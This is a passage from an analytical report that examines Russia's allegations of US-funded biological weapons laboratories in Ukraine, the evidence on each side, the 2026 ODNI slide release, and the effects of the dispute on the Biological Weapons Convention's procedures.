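The Russian exhibit with the most figures is a report on the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa, home of the central laboratory that the Americans had paid for. Inspectors from Ukraine's own health ministry visited in December 2018. According to the Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022), they counted 654 strains of bacteria in the national collection: 422 of cholera, 189 of tularemia, 32 of anthrax and 11 of brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch. They found no records of the strains' condition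 and no evidence that the institute needed so many tubes of the same strain at different passages (rounds of regrowing a culture). Only one of the institute's three research studies that year used the live collection. Russia concluded that such a stock could have no peaceful purpose in a country without large outbreaks of these diseases.

The report shows a large and badly documented collection. This is a safety problem, and a fair criticism of the American programme, which was supposed to fix such problems. But Russia's summary of the report mentions no bulk production and no equipment for dispersing germs, both of which a weapons programme would need. A public health institute keeps strains to help it identify a germ when someone falls ill. Russia took the lack of research as suspicious, but an idle collection is at least as consistent with neglect as with a secret programme. As Russia's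 paper mentions, some of the stock came from a closed Odesa factory that had used it for an ordinary purpose, making diagnostic products.

Russia was careless with the figures. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) lists 422 cholera "storage units", while the paper addressed to Ukraine lists 422 strains and 497 storage units. The second paper also seems to date the inspectors' report to February 2018, ten months before they visited. These are probably slips, and correcting them would not strengthen Russia's argument.

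Russia also objected to the choice of germs. It said the American programme gave priority to anthrax, tularemia and Crimean-Congo fever while Ukrainian doctors were struggling with measles, rubella and tuberculosis. This was true, but the programme's purpose was to guard and detect germs that someone might use as weapons. Ukrainians might have gained more from help with measles, but that is a complaint about priorities in foreign aid. Glanders is harder to explain. The Pentagon paid to study this disease, which mainly affects horses, although Ukraine had never recorded a case. The Pentagon's general answer is that laboratories also prepare for diseases that may arrive from abroad. Russia's paper is muddled here too, describing project TAP-6 first as a study of swine fever in wild boar and later as a study of glanders.

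In a paper to the United States, Russia said that the migratory-bird and bat projects, UP-4 and P-781, examined how these animals could spread dangerous infections, including bird flu, plague and coronaviruses, in an area that included Russian territory. Russia added that the animals "can be considered as delivery means". That is Russia's interpretation, and the paper quotes nothing from the project documents about infecting or releasing an animal. Wild birds carry flu across borders, so a country on their route has good reason to study what they carry and where they go. They would also make a poor weapon for Ukraine, because nobody can aim them and they would infect Ukrainian farms too.

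The mosquito drone comes from US patent 8,967,029, granted in March 2015 for an unmanned aircraft that would release infected mosquitoes. The patent's description is as bad as Russia said. It includes a claim that the device could "wipe out 100 percent of the enemy troops" and praise for sickness as a military tool. Russia argued that American law allows a patent only with a complete description of an actual machine, so the device must exist and be ready for manufacture. This misreads the law. An inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, but does not need to have built one. A patent is also a private right and does not show that any government wants the device. Russia can fairly ask why an American office approved a patent for something the BWC would ban, but its paper contains nothing that connects the drone with Ukraine.

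Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* recounts some of Russia's lesser evidence. Russia told the September meeting about a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and it cited two reports, from 2016 and 2017, by the Kherson branch of Ukraine's own security service. By Russia's account, the branch warned that the Pentagon was gaining control over Ukrainian laboratories and that foreign specialists could learn about strategic work in them. That is a counter-intelligence concern about foreign access to sensitive sites, and Russia does not claim that the branch reported any weapon.

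Since 2014, Russia had held two laboratories that the Americans had upgraded, and it captured others in 2022. If these had been weapons laboratories, Russian forces should have been able to show machinery or munitions, or staff willing to describe them. Russia mainly presented a culture inventory, project descriptions, funding records and a patent. The lack of physical evidence counts against the charge, but it is not conclusive because Ukrainian staff had destroyed germ samples before the Russians arrived. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022), a network of non-governmental groups, reported that experts around the world saw nothing in the published material inconsistent with peaceful research.

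### How the story spread

Zanders traces the start of the campaign to Georgia in early 2008, a few months before Russia invaded. The campaign intensified in 2011, when an American-funded public health laboratory opened outside Tbilisi. One of the first articles about Ukraine, published in October 2013, attacked a planned laboratory near Kharkiv and claimed that the Pentagon was collecting other countries' germs for its weapons programme. After Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014, the Bulgarian blogger Dilyana Gaytandzhieva published graphs and documents that later appeared in Russia's official case. Some may have come from an anti-plague station in Crimea, which Russia had annexed.

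China was also involved before the full invasion. On 4 February 2022 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin said in a joint statement that biological weapons activities by the United States and its allies raised "serious concerns". According to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, Chinese officials also amplified false claims by Gaytandzhieva.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. American social media users soon claimed that Russian forces were targeting secret weapons laboratories, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Social Media Posts Misrepresent U.S.-Ukraine Threat Reduction Program* (2022) documents. On 6 March the Russian government tweeted that its forces had found evidence that Kyiv had carried out an "emergency clean-up" to hide a Pentagon-funded military germ programme. The next day the Russian military said Ukraine had a network of 30 laboratories.

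At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 8 March, Senator Marco Rubio asked Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, whether Ukraine had chemical or biological weapons. She replied that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that Washington was working with the Ukrainians to keep research materials out of Russian hands. Her answer was accurate but badly judged. It didn't include a denial, and to the many viewers who had never heard of the programme, it sounded as if she had accidentally revealed a secret.

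The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026) names Tucker Carlson and Steve Bannon among the prominent Americans who amplified the Russian claims. It also quotes Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman, as saying in 2022 that "25 to 30 U.S.-funded biolabs in Ukraine" were researching dangerous pathogens. She later said she was worried about the laboratories' security and was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Members of both parties accused her of repeating Russian propaganda.

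Gabbard's 2022 statement was close to the facts, and the Pentagon's count of supported sites was higher than hers. The word "biolab" caused much of the confusion, because it can mean a clinic that tests for cholera or a place where people make weapons. An official who denied the second could seem to be denying the first. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, chose her words carefully when she told the Security Council that the United States supported no biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but a listener could easily miss the word "weapons". When the Pentagon mentioned the 46 sites again in June 2022, Ben Swann, who had worked for the Russian state broadcaster RT, announced that it had finally admitted to them, although it had published the same number three months earlier.

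We cannot tell from the volume of posts and broadcasts how many people believed the weapons charge. Ukraine did have American-funded laboratories, so a survey would be of little use unless it measured belief in the weapons charge separately from belief that the laboratories existed.

### Germs in a war zone

The war made laboratories in Ukraine a real hazard in March 2022. A shell could hit a building that stored anthrax, freezers could lose power, or soldiers could open containers without knowing what was in them. The World Health Organization reportedly advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples for this reason, and the Pentagon said Ukraine's health ministry had ordered their safe disposal.

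On 13 May 2022 Russia's UN mission (2022) told the Security Council about a record from a Mariupol laboratory, dated 25 February, of the destruction of a collection that included cholera, tularemia and anthrax. Russia presented the destruction as evidence of a weapons programme. A careful laboratory would also have destroyed its germs and recorded doing so the day after the invasion began. The destruction itself therefore favours neither account, though people hiding a weapons programme would have had less reason to leave a dated list of what they had destroyed.

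There was reason to worry about safety because the laboratories held dangerous germs and an army was approaching. Those facts are not evidence of weapons work, which would also involve an intention to use the germs to harm people. On 10 March 2022, Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the intelligence agencies she oversaw did not assess that Ukraine was pursuing biological or nuclear weapons. Other American officials continued to warn that Russian forces might seize pathogen collections.

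The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 11 March that the UN was "not aware" of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. People who reject Russia's claim have often quoted this statement, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lentzos notes that another UN official explained in October that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. According to DTRA, a CBS News crew visited a Kyiv laboratory in May, but the crew could not have ruled out secret work either.

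American officials said at the time that Russia might plant evidence or use a biological weapon in Ukraine and blame someone else. The State Department has also long accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. These claims deserve the same test as Russia's, but the public could not examine most of the intelligence behind them.

### The charge grows, and Washington joins in

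On 9 April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, told a government commission that NATO countries, particularly the United States, ran more than 300 secretive medical laboratories across Asia, Africa and Europe. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a news site in Benin, reports his claim that the laboratories used artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed genetic parts, to develop pathogens faster. He offered no documents. Adding AI made the charge sound current and made it harder to check, because software for designing a vaccine would look much like software for designing a germ, and inspecting stored samples might not reveal either.

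Two months later, the accusers got unexpected help from Gabbard, who was by then Donald Trump's Director of National Intelligence. On 12 June 2026, a week before she left office, she released what her office, ODNI, called new evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries.

ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) makes three main charges. The first is that many of the laboratories had worked with highly contagious germs under little oversight, and that some had done gain-of-function research, which alters a germ and may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The second is that the war put some of the laboratories in Ukraine at risk. The third is that powerful people, including members of the Biden administration's national security team, had lied about the laboratories' existence and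 smeared anyone who mentioned them as a traitor or foreign asset. Gabbard also ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more information on such laboratories abroad.

Parts of this are reasonable, since an accident in a foreign laboratory could hurt Americans, and a government that pays for work on dangerous germs should know what the work is. Gabbard also had reason to resent some of the abuse she received in 2022. Her press release does not accuse the United States or Ukraine of making biological weapons, and that omission matters for what followed.

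### Four slides

ODNI's *IC Analysis* (2026), the evidence that accompanied the press release, consists of four slides.

The first comes from an intelligence assessment and is mostly blacked out. According to a sympathetic Fox News report, *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation* (Macias, 2026), it concerns a veterinary laboratory in Kharkiv that had Pentagon funding and held hundreds of samples of dangerous pathogens. The assessment warned that the war might damage the laboratory or leave it in Russian hands, and that Russian propagandists might target it.

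According to the second slide, the United States built or supported over 40 laboratories in Ukraine. The slide mentions "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era" (BW stands for biological weapons or warfare) and lists germs that include anthrax, plague, Ebola and Marburg virus. It does not show which laboratory held which germ or cite a source for the list. Russia's own summary of the Odesa inventory, drawn from a document Russia considered damning, includes neither Ebola nor Marburg.

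The third slide lists the costs of four laboratories, between about $1.7 million and $3.5 million each. It cites an embassy website as showing that permits to work with pathogens were "in progress" for two of them, so its maker relied at least partly on a public web page. The last slide, titled "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry", includes the claim that the United States paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genomes of bird flu and other viruses. People who track outbreaks routinely read virus genomes.

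Only the Kharkiv slide has a declassification stamp. The other three are marked unclassified in their headings, which weakens the claim that officials had hidden the information. In a fact-check for the Irish news site The Journal, *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, Raymond (2026) points out that the slides do not mention 120 laboratories in 30 countries or gain-of-function research. He also writes, incorrectly, that they do not mention American funding, though the third slide lists American payments. Gabbard's evidence therefore supports only the part of her case that the Pentagon had already published. DTRA says that it sponsored no gain-of-function research in Ukraine, and nothing in the slides contradicts this.

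Specialists in defence against biological attack were scathing. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, said none of the material came from a finished intelligence product. It described the Kharkiv slide as a draft memo with unresolved comments in its margins and called a map in the release grossly inaccurate. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the release a "nothing burger". The newsletter is openly hostile to Gabbard, but readers can check much of its criticism against the slides.

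The most serious charge against the ODNI release concerns the origin of two slides. Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist and Trump supporter, compared the release with earlier Russian material and said ODNI had put its own branding on Russian graphics. The Pandora Report agrees that the last two slides come directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. The Kyiv Independent more cautiously reports that one slide reproduces material on the American contractor Black & Veatch, and that Russia had circulated similar documents at the UN.

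The resemblance may exist because ODNI staff copied Russian slides or because both governments drew on the same American contractor's papers. Copying would be far more embarrassing for ODNI, but in either case the slides were not a second, independent source, because the underlying facts about buildings and budgets came from the American programme. The KGB had created a similar illusion of independent confirmation with the *Patriot* letter, but this time the accused government itself supplied the second citation.

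Ukraine's foreign ministry replied the next day. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, the ministry said Ukraine had never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons and the laboratories were ordinary diagnostic, scientific and reference facilities. It also said the 2022 consultations had settled the question, which overstated the result. Russia failed to prove its case there, but the meeting ended without agreement on an outcome.

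### How Russia used the release

RT published a story the same day saying that the documents confirmed Russia's claims about work with potential bioweapons. Russia Herald's *US publishes docs on dangerous Ukrainian biolabs* preserves an early copy, which is two sentences long and ends with a promise of details to follow.

Other Russian outlets soon used the details. TASS ran a separate story on the construction costs on 16 June, *Pentagon invests over $11 million in establishment of biolabs in Ukraine*, although the totals for the four laboratories on the slide add up to only about $9.3 million. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that the American release matched what she and the defence ministry had been saying for years. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian disinformation, told the Kyiv Independent that a network of fake accounts known as Matryoshka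 had put out at least six fabricated videos about the release in one day.

In September the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions, and said this showed they could not dispute the facts. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reported the complaint to its Russian readers but also mentioned that the Security Council had rejected an inquiry in 2022. Both countries had given long replies at the September 2022 meeting, which Russia considered insufficient.

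On 20 October 2026, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov raised Gabbard's release in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026) quotes him as saying that work on components of biological weapons in Ukraine had taken place or was still going on. He described Gabbard's statements as an admission that confirmed Russia's complaints. Gabbard had said that the United States paid for risky experiments, but not that it had worked on weapons.

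Vzglyad's *МИД* (2026) reports that Vorontsov went further on Odesa, saying the Americans had directly labelled the city's central laboratory as a place for "storing bioweapons", based on data Gabbard had presented. The nearest wording in the text of the slides is about storing Soviet-era pathogens, which the United States had paid to secure, not American weapons. That line refers to Ukraine's laboratories in general. The slide about costs names the Odesa laboratory and gives its price and permit date.

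News outlets quickly reported the speech in several languages. Sputnik Türkiye's *Rusya Dışişleri* (2026) carried it in Turkish within the hour. In Cuba, Radio Santa Cruz's *Diplomático ruso* attributed the charge to the diplomat in its headline and added a Russian defence ministry claim that the Americans had taken all their materials out of Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. That claim is hard to reconcile with Vorontsov's suggestion that weapons work could still be going on there. The headline in the Venezuelan newspaper Últimas Noticias, *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania*, dropped the attribution and presented the Pentagon's support for developing biological weapons in Ukraine as proven.

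The alleged number of laboratories has kept rising. Alexei Shevtsov of Russia's Security Council said in September that Gabbard's figure of 120 was far too low and that the true number was above 330. By November Anna Popova, the head of Russia's public health agency, was citing more than 400. Pogled.info favours the Russian view, but even its *Над 400 обекта с чуждо финансиране действат по границите на ОДКС*, a Bulgarian reworking of a Russian article, explains that Russian officials also count small regional health stations and veterinary posts. Counted this way, the total rises when a country uses Western money to improve its veterinary service.

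### When the accused state's own official agrees

Washington does not appear to have published a correction. The Pentagon's June 2022 fact sheet, which says Ukraine has no biological weapons programme, is still on an American government website, with a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be out of date. A State Department page that explained the programme in 2020 is no longer available. A foreign journalist looking for the American position will find ODNI's press release more easily than the documents that put it in context.

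An admission is usually strong evidence when it embarrasses whoever makes it, as Russia's 1992 admission about the AIDS story did. Gabbard's release instead embarrassed her political opponents and supported her own statements from 2022. She may well have believed all of it, and nothing in the slides shows that she was acting for Russia. But she had reasons to make the claim whether or not it was true, so the fact that it came from her office should not make it much more credible.

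The release also makes it harder to identify where the story began. Until June 2026, a researcher who found the laboratory claims in a Turkish or Venezuelan newspaper could usually trace them to a Russian source. Now the newspaper's source may be an American intelligence agency, and its editor can truthfully say that he was quoting the US government. Calling the claims "Russian disinformation" will persuade fewer of the newspaper's readers, even where that accurately describes how the weapons allegation began.

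Gabbard said that the United States funded laboratories, that they handled dangerous germs and that officials concealed this. Russia says that the laboratories developed weapons. Gabbard's first two statements are broadly true of Ukraine, but the Pentagon's publications contradict the third. Even if all three were true, Russia would still have to prove that the laboratories developed weapons.

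## What did the accusations do to the Biological Weapons Convention?

Before 2022, governments had rarely used the complaints procedures of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Only one state had called a formal meeting under Article V, and none had taken an Article VI complaint to the UN Security Council. Russia did both within four months. It then raised the dispute at the treaty's five-yearly review conference.

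### Two consultations

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of deliberately spreading *Thrips palmi*, a small insect that damages crops, over the island. The parties met but could not reach consensus, so they neither upheld nor dismissed the charge. *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Law, attributes the deadlock to the design of the procedure. The meeting decides by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused take part. A guilty state can therefore block a finding that it cheated, and a state that made a false charge can block a finding that its target is innocent.

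On 29 June 2022, Russia requested the convention's second formal consultative meeting. After a short procedural session in August, the parties met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), 89 of them took part, along with Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The sessions were private, with no broadcast or summary records. Governments could publish their own papers, so most of what outsiders know about the exchange comes from the states involved in the dispute.

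Russia presented its case on the first day, and Ukraine and the United States replied that day and the next. According to Quinn (2022) in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*, the Americans complained that Russia's diplomatic note to them contained assertions but no questions. They still responded about the funding, the wildlife studies and three American patents. The discussion of the patents was the kind of exchange a consultation is supposed to produce. The Americans said that several countries, including Russia, had granted similar ones, but conceded that it might be useful to discuss how to identify and handle such applications.

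Another 42 states made statements on 7 September, two of them on behalf of groups. The parties then adopted a short report in which they welcomed the efforts of all three countries to clarify their positions, confirmed that the consultation had followed the agreed rules, and recorded that they had reached no consensus on the outcome.

Ukraine later told the Security Council that the overwhelming majority of the 89 states had found its presentation and the American one accurate and persuasive. The report does not support this. Most governments rejected the charge in their statements, according to Arms Control Law, but about a third of the states present made no statement that day, even if we count the EU members represented by the Czech Republic as having spoken. Those that did speak included Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela.

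### The complaint to the Security Council

On 24 October 2022 Russia sent the Council a 309-page letter with its Article VI complaint and a draft resolution. The resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to report by 30 November. Russia and the United States would have sat on it, but Ukraine would not. The Arms Control Association, an American non-governmental group, noted that the draft did not explain how the commission or its investigation would work.

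Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Security Council on 27 October that Article VI of the Convention gives no guidance on what kind of investigation the Council may order, according to a UN summary of the debate. The Convention's parties had never written any guidance either. Russia's ambassador spoke of "dispatching" the commission, which may have meant visits to laboratories. UN investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter its territory, including the parts that Russian troops held. Evidence that Russia had collected under occupation would also have been hard to rely on.

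The Council voted on 2 November:

| Vote | Members |
|---|---|
| For (2) | China, Russia |
| Against (3) | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained (10) | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

The draft resolution fell short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if nobody had voted against it. The three Western powers therefore did not veto the investigation, although they could have. Arms Control Law argues that a veto was impossible because the Council treated the vote as procedural. It cites the Council president's announcement that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". But presidents use that wording for any draft that gets fewer than nine votes, so it does not show what kind of vote this was.

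The ten governments that abstained disagreed widely about the charge. In the October debate, Ireland said further investigation was neither warranted nor useful. Norway said the Russian documents it had studied pointed to peaceful cooperation. Mexico wanted credible evidence before the Council considered an investigation, and suggested taking the matter to the treaty's review conference. Brazil also asked for solid evidence, and wanted a procedure in place because nobody had made such a complaint before. Gabon was closer to Russia's position and called for an impartial inquiry.

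According to an unofficial account in Arms Control Law, several Council members asked Russia to write a precise mandate and working rules into the draft. Russia reportedly did not, perhaps because negotiating them would have used up the few weeks before its own deadline. After the vote, several governments that had abstained said a complainant should not bring the Council evidence that had already failed to persuade another formal meeting. Some developing countries also worried that an investigation without proper rules would cast suspicion on the peaceful scientific cooperation that Article X of the treaty promises them.

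The vote shows that very few governments wanted this investigation, but the 13 that did not vote for it had not necessarily judged the charge false. The two votes in favour are also weak evidence that either government believed it. China said that the September meeting had not fully answered Russia's questions and that an investigation was reasonable, but it did not endorse the accusation. Arms Control Law makes the plausible guess that the precedent attracted China because it would have given China a seat on any later commission, including one investigating China.

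Responding to the vote, the Russian diplomat Polyanskiy said his country was "extremely disappointed" and accused Western countries of behaving as if the law did not apply to them, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022).

### The conference that lost its declaration

The BWC's Ninth Review Conference opened in Geneva less than four weeks after the vote. In *Diplomacy disrupted*, Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the conference was spent on the Russian claims. Sundelson listened to all the public recordings and timed every passage about the claims, including direct argument, veiled references, Russia's related proposals, discussion of how to record the Article V and VI cases, and interruptions on points of order. She and a second researcher then separately coded transcripts of the Russian statements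 to identify how Russia presented its case.

Discussion of the claims took up 184.95 minutes, or 5.47 per cent of the recorded time. Russia spoke for 83.5 of those minutes, the Western group of states for 46.5 and the Eastern European group for 29.2. In the part that dealt directly with whether the claims had merit, states spoke for 49 minutes in support and 45.1 against. Only Russia and China argued in support, and China did so for less than three minutes. Most replies were short and dismissive, and only the United States and Georgia spoke against the claims for more than three minutes at a time.

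Three hours is about the length of one of the conference's 30 scheduled sessions. The true figure is probably higher, since six sessions were wholly or partly closed and nobody recorded the informal talks. But some of this time was not wasted, because the conference reviews the treaty article by article and would have had to discuss the first use of Article VI whoever had made the complaint.

The accusations did more damage at the conference because it also decides by consensus. Its final document usually contains a Final Declaration, in which the parties review how the treaty has worked since they last met. Russia insisted that the Declaration describe its concerns about Ukraine as unresolved. The United States, Ukraine and others would accept only a statement that a party had invoked the two articles. With time running out, the conference's president cut the entire Declaration, including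 proposals unrelated to the dispute.

Russia blamed the United States for this, though both sides refused to give way. Russia's wording was accurate in a narrow sense, because the September meeting had ended without agreement. But the United States could not accept it without endorsing a document that implied it might be breaking the treaty. It had good reason to refuse, and Russia could easily have predicted that it would. A state that makes a charge it cannot prove can use the consensus rule to make the accused choose between a damaging text and no text.

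Russia also cited its charge when it opposed other countries' proposals. Panama wanted the parties to consider how biological attacks affect men and women differently and to involve both equally in preventing them. France, Senegal and Togo proposed a website where countries could share good practice in laboratory safety and security. Russia replied that the conference should first deal with violations of the treaty's key articles. Both proposals ended up in an annex, without any decision to carry them out. Russia might have blocked them even without the charge, since it also called gender a premature subject and said that laboratory safety was not part of the treaty's core.

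Some organisations with no part in the dispute lost their chance to speak. NATO's representative used the time set aside for international bodies to condemn Russia's "disinformation" about the laboratories. Russia interrupted, arguing that such bodies had no formal right to make statements. The president tried and failed to settle the question in private, so the organisations still waiting never spoke. At the parties' annual meeting in 2023, Russia cited the NATO speech and refused to adopt the rules of procedure unless they barred both intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations from speaking. Delegates in Geneva waited while the chair tried and failed to find a compromise. NATO's complaint was legitimate, but making it there gave Russia a chance to object to outside organisations speaking.

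Sundelson and colleagues studied only one conference. Without timings from earlier conferences, we cannot tell whether the parties would otherwise have spent those three hours on something useful or on a different quarrel. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of the allegations is hard to separate from that of the war, and that Russia might have interrupted NATO's representative whatever the representative said.

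The study also assumes, without testing, that the claims were false. It bases this on denials by the accused governments, on the 42 states it counts as having refuted or dismissed the charge by September 2022, and on a 2018 visit by experts from 17 countries to an American-funded laboratory in Georgia. The visit is not evidence about Ukraine. The official report of the September meeting also gives the number 42, but for all the states that made statements, including some friendly to Russia, so the two figures presumably count different states. The assumption is still reasonable, given how weak Russia's exhibits were. If it were wrong, the timings and the loss of the Declaration would be unchanged, but calling the time wasted would no longer be fair.

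### Did the procedures fail?

The treaty arguably handled the accusations well. Russia got a hearing, and the countries it accused answered in detail before nearly half of the treaty's parties. Few governments supported the charge, and the UN Security Council declined to start an improvised investigation on evidence that most of its members found unconvincing. Mexico and Kenya still urged governments to use the treaty's own mechanisms.

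The Review Conference also set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said this had broken a 21-year deadlock. Six weeks after the Council vote, governments committed themselves to years of meetings about the treaty, which they would hardly have done if they had given up on it.

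This is a good answer to the claim that Russia wrecked the BWC, but a less convincing defence of the complaints procedures. Innocent states that answered the accusations were not formally cleared. Russia could still say that nobody had answered its questions, and it was saying so in 2026. The sessions were closed, so the public heard the accusation but could not hear the replies. American delegates told the Review Conference that Russia had circulated a draft on the outcome of the September meeting before hearing either reply. If so, no answer could have satisfied Russia. A consultation can clear up a misunderstanding only if the accuser is willing to accept a good explanation.

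There is no good evidence that Russia's accusations have made governments less willing to bring real charges to the BWC. Showing this would require a case in which a government had evidence of a violation but kept it from the treaty's procedures because of the accusations, and no such case is publicly known. Governments have invoked Article V only twice in about 50 years, so complaints are too rare for a decline to be meaningful.

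Honest accusers may have more to fear from the remedies. Arms Control Law proposes that the parties reject any Article VI complaint that relies on evidence which an earlier formal meeting found inconclusive. That would have stopped Russia from resubmitting its file. But any accused state can make an Article V meeting inconclusive by withholding its consent. If the United States had called such a meeting about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union could have blocked a finding and then argued that the evidence was no longer admissible. (It could also have vetoed an investigation, so the United States would have lost little in that case. A country accused by its neighbour, with no veto of its own, would gain a new way to escape.)

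The post also suggests replacing consensus with a large majority vote, which would stop one state from blocking everyone else. But the post acknowledges that the vote would express what governments collectively believed and would not establish a fact. Governments would also be voting on their friends and rivals.

The BWC has no inspectors, so it relies heavily on a shared belief that nobody should have these weapons. Sundelson and colleagues warn that, in the longer term, repeated charges could persuade governments that others are cheating, and some may then start to think about weapons of their own. But their study offers no evidence that this is happening, and they caution that they did not test how the Russian statements affected anyone.

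### Russia's case for verification

At the Review Conference, Russia argued that its unresolved charge showed why the treaty needed a legally binding verification system, and that the United States had blocked one since 2001. Russia was right about the history. The parties began negotiating a protocol to add such a system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed. The American negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Sundelson and colleagues point out that the United States has since expressed interest in new talks, which Russia did not mention.

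Many governments that did not support Russia's charge also want verification. In the Council debate of October 2022, India and Brazil called for a binding protocol, while Ghana and Gabon called for a verification system. All four abstained a week later. Sundelson and colleagues suggest that Russia linked its accusation to this popular cause to make the accusation look more legitimate. They may well be right, but a sincere accuser who could not prove a charge would also argue for verification.

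The argument is partly right. Agreed inspections could have given Ukraine and the United States an independent finding to show other governments, and could have done the same for a country that had discovered a real violation. But that is a reason to want verification whether or not anyone in Ukraine was making weapons, so it doesn't support the accusation. Inspections also might not have satisfied Russia. It dismissed the 2018 visit to the Georgian laboratory as prearranged by Western countries. Arms Control Law notes that Russia has also rejected international inspectors' findings on chemical weapons in Syria, even though the treaty covering those weapons has a full inspection system. Inspectors could mainly have helped governments that had not taken a side and had only the parties' own accounts to go on.

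Russia also said that the United States opposed verification to hide illegal work, but that does not follow from the opposition alone. A government with nothing to hide might still want to protect commercial secrets, or might believe that inspectors could not reliably tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory and would give false reassurance. Still, a state that turns down inspections makes accusations against itself easier to believe, and this has been true of the United States since 2001.

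At the conference, Russia proposed a form on which governments would declare their biological activities abroad and a procedure for Article VI investigations. Sundelson and colleagues observe that other governments might seem to accept Russia's charge if they agreed, but might lose its consent on other matters if they refused. Yet Brazil had asked for an Article VI procedure in October, and Ebo had told the Council that none existed, so a government making an honest accusation would also need one.

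### The talks since 2022

The working group that came out of the conference covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and it also decides by consensus. Guthrie, who writes daily accounts of BWC meetings, recorded that it did not adopt its final report in December 2025, and its work continued into 2026. His reports on the August session, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), describe slow progress. When the session closed on 21 August, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft. But the remaining text includes some of the oldest disputes, and no government has to stand by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report.

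The quarrel over Ukraine's laboratories played only a small visible part. Russia wanted the report to say that the parties should consider existing proposals for new declarations, including its own proposal on overseas military laboratories. Delegates agreed on text about this on the last day, after the United States and Iran both asked for more time. Russia and Iran had raised objections in several recent sessions, and a week before this session their ministers had promised to cooperate more closely on matters including the BWC.

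The hardest subject was export controls. Some countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, and the sellers want to keep the decision to themselves. The parties have argued over this at every review conference for decades, so they can clearly reach a deadlock without a false allegation.

The United States caused some of the delay. It questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, and it alone opposed letting donors from outside the treaty, such as the EU, pay into a planned fund for international cooperation. Russia's complaint that the United States is reluctant to accept binding verification therefore still has some basis. Delegates did settle almost all of the list of topics for future verification talks, but adopting it would only commit them to keep talking and would not start any inspections.

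*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, published on 1 September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also found progress uneven and questioned whether it was enough to finish on time. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to the next Review Conference in 2027. Bencini warned on his last working day in Geneva that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

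Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks after such a failure. He has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. Their doubts are the clearest sign so far that people are losing faith in the BWC, but Guthrie links them to the prospect of more fruitless negotiation and does not mention false allegations. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as another forum.

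On 20 October 2026, Russia also joined China, Iran and 15 other states in asking the UN Secretary-General to review the rules under which he investigates the suspected use of chemical or biological weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The core rules date from 1990, so there may be a good technical case for updating them. They also matter politically, because the Secretary-General can open such an investigation without a vote in the Security Council. A review could make these investigations more reliable or easier to obstruct, and Sputnik mentions no specific change that the 18 states want. The rules cover only the use of weapons, so they could not have settled a charge that laboratories in Ukraine were developing weapons.

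## When is it reasonable to discount a rival's warning?

The Biological Weapons Convention produced no finding on Russia's charges, so each government had to decide how far to believe them. Suppose a rival that has lied about such things before tells a government that a foreign laboratory has let a dangerous germ escape. The government would be foolish to take the rival's word, but the warning may still be true.

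### What a doubtful warning is worth

How far the warning should change the government's mind depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, as the government saw it before the warning. Let h be the chance that the rival would give the warning if the hazard were real, and f the chance that it would give the warning if there were no hazard. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

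belief after the warning = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

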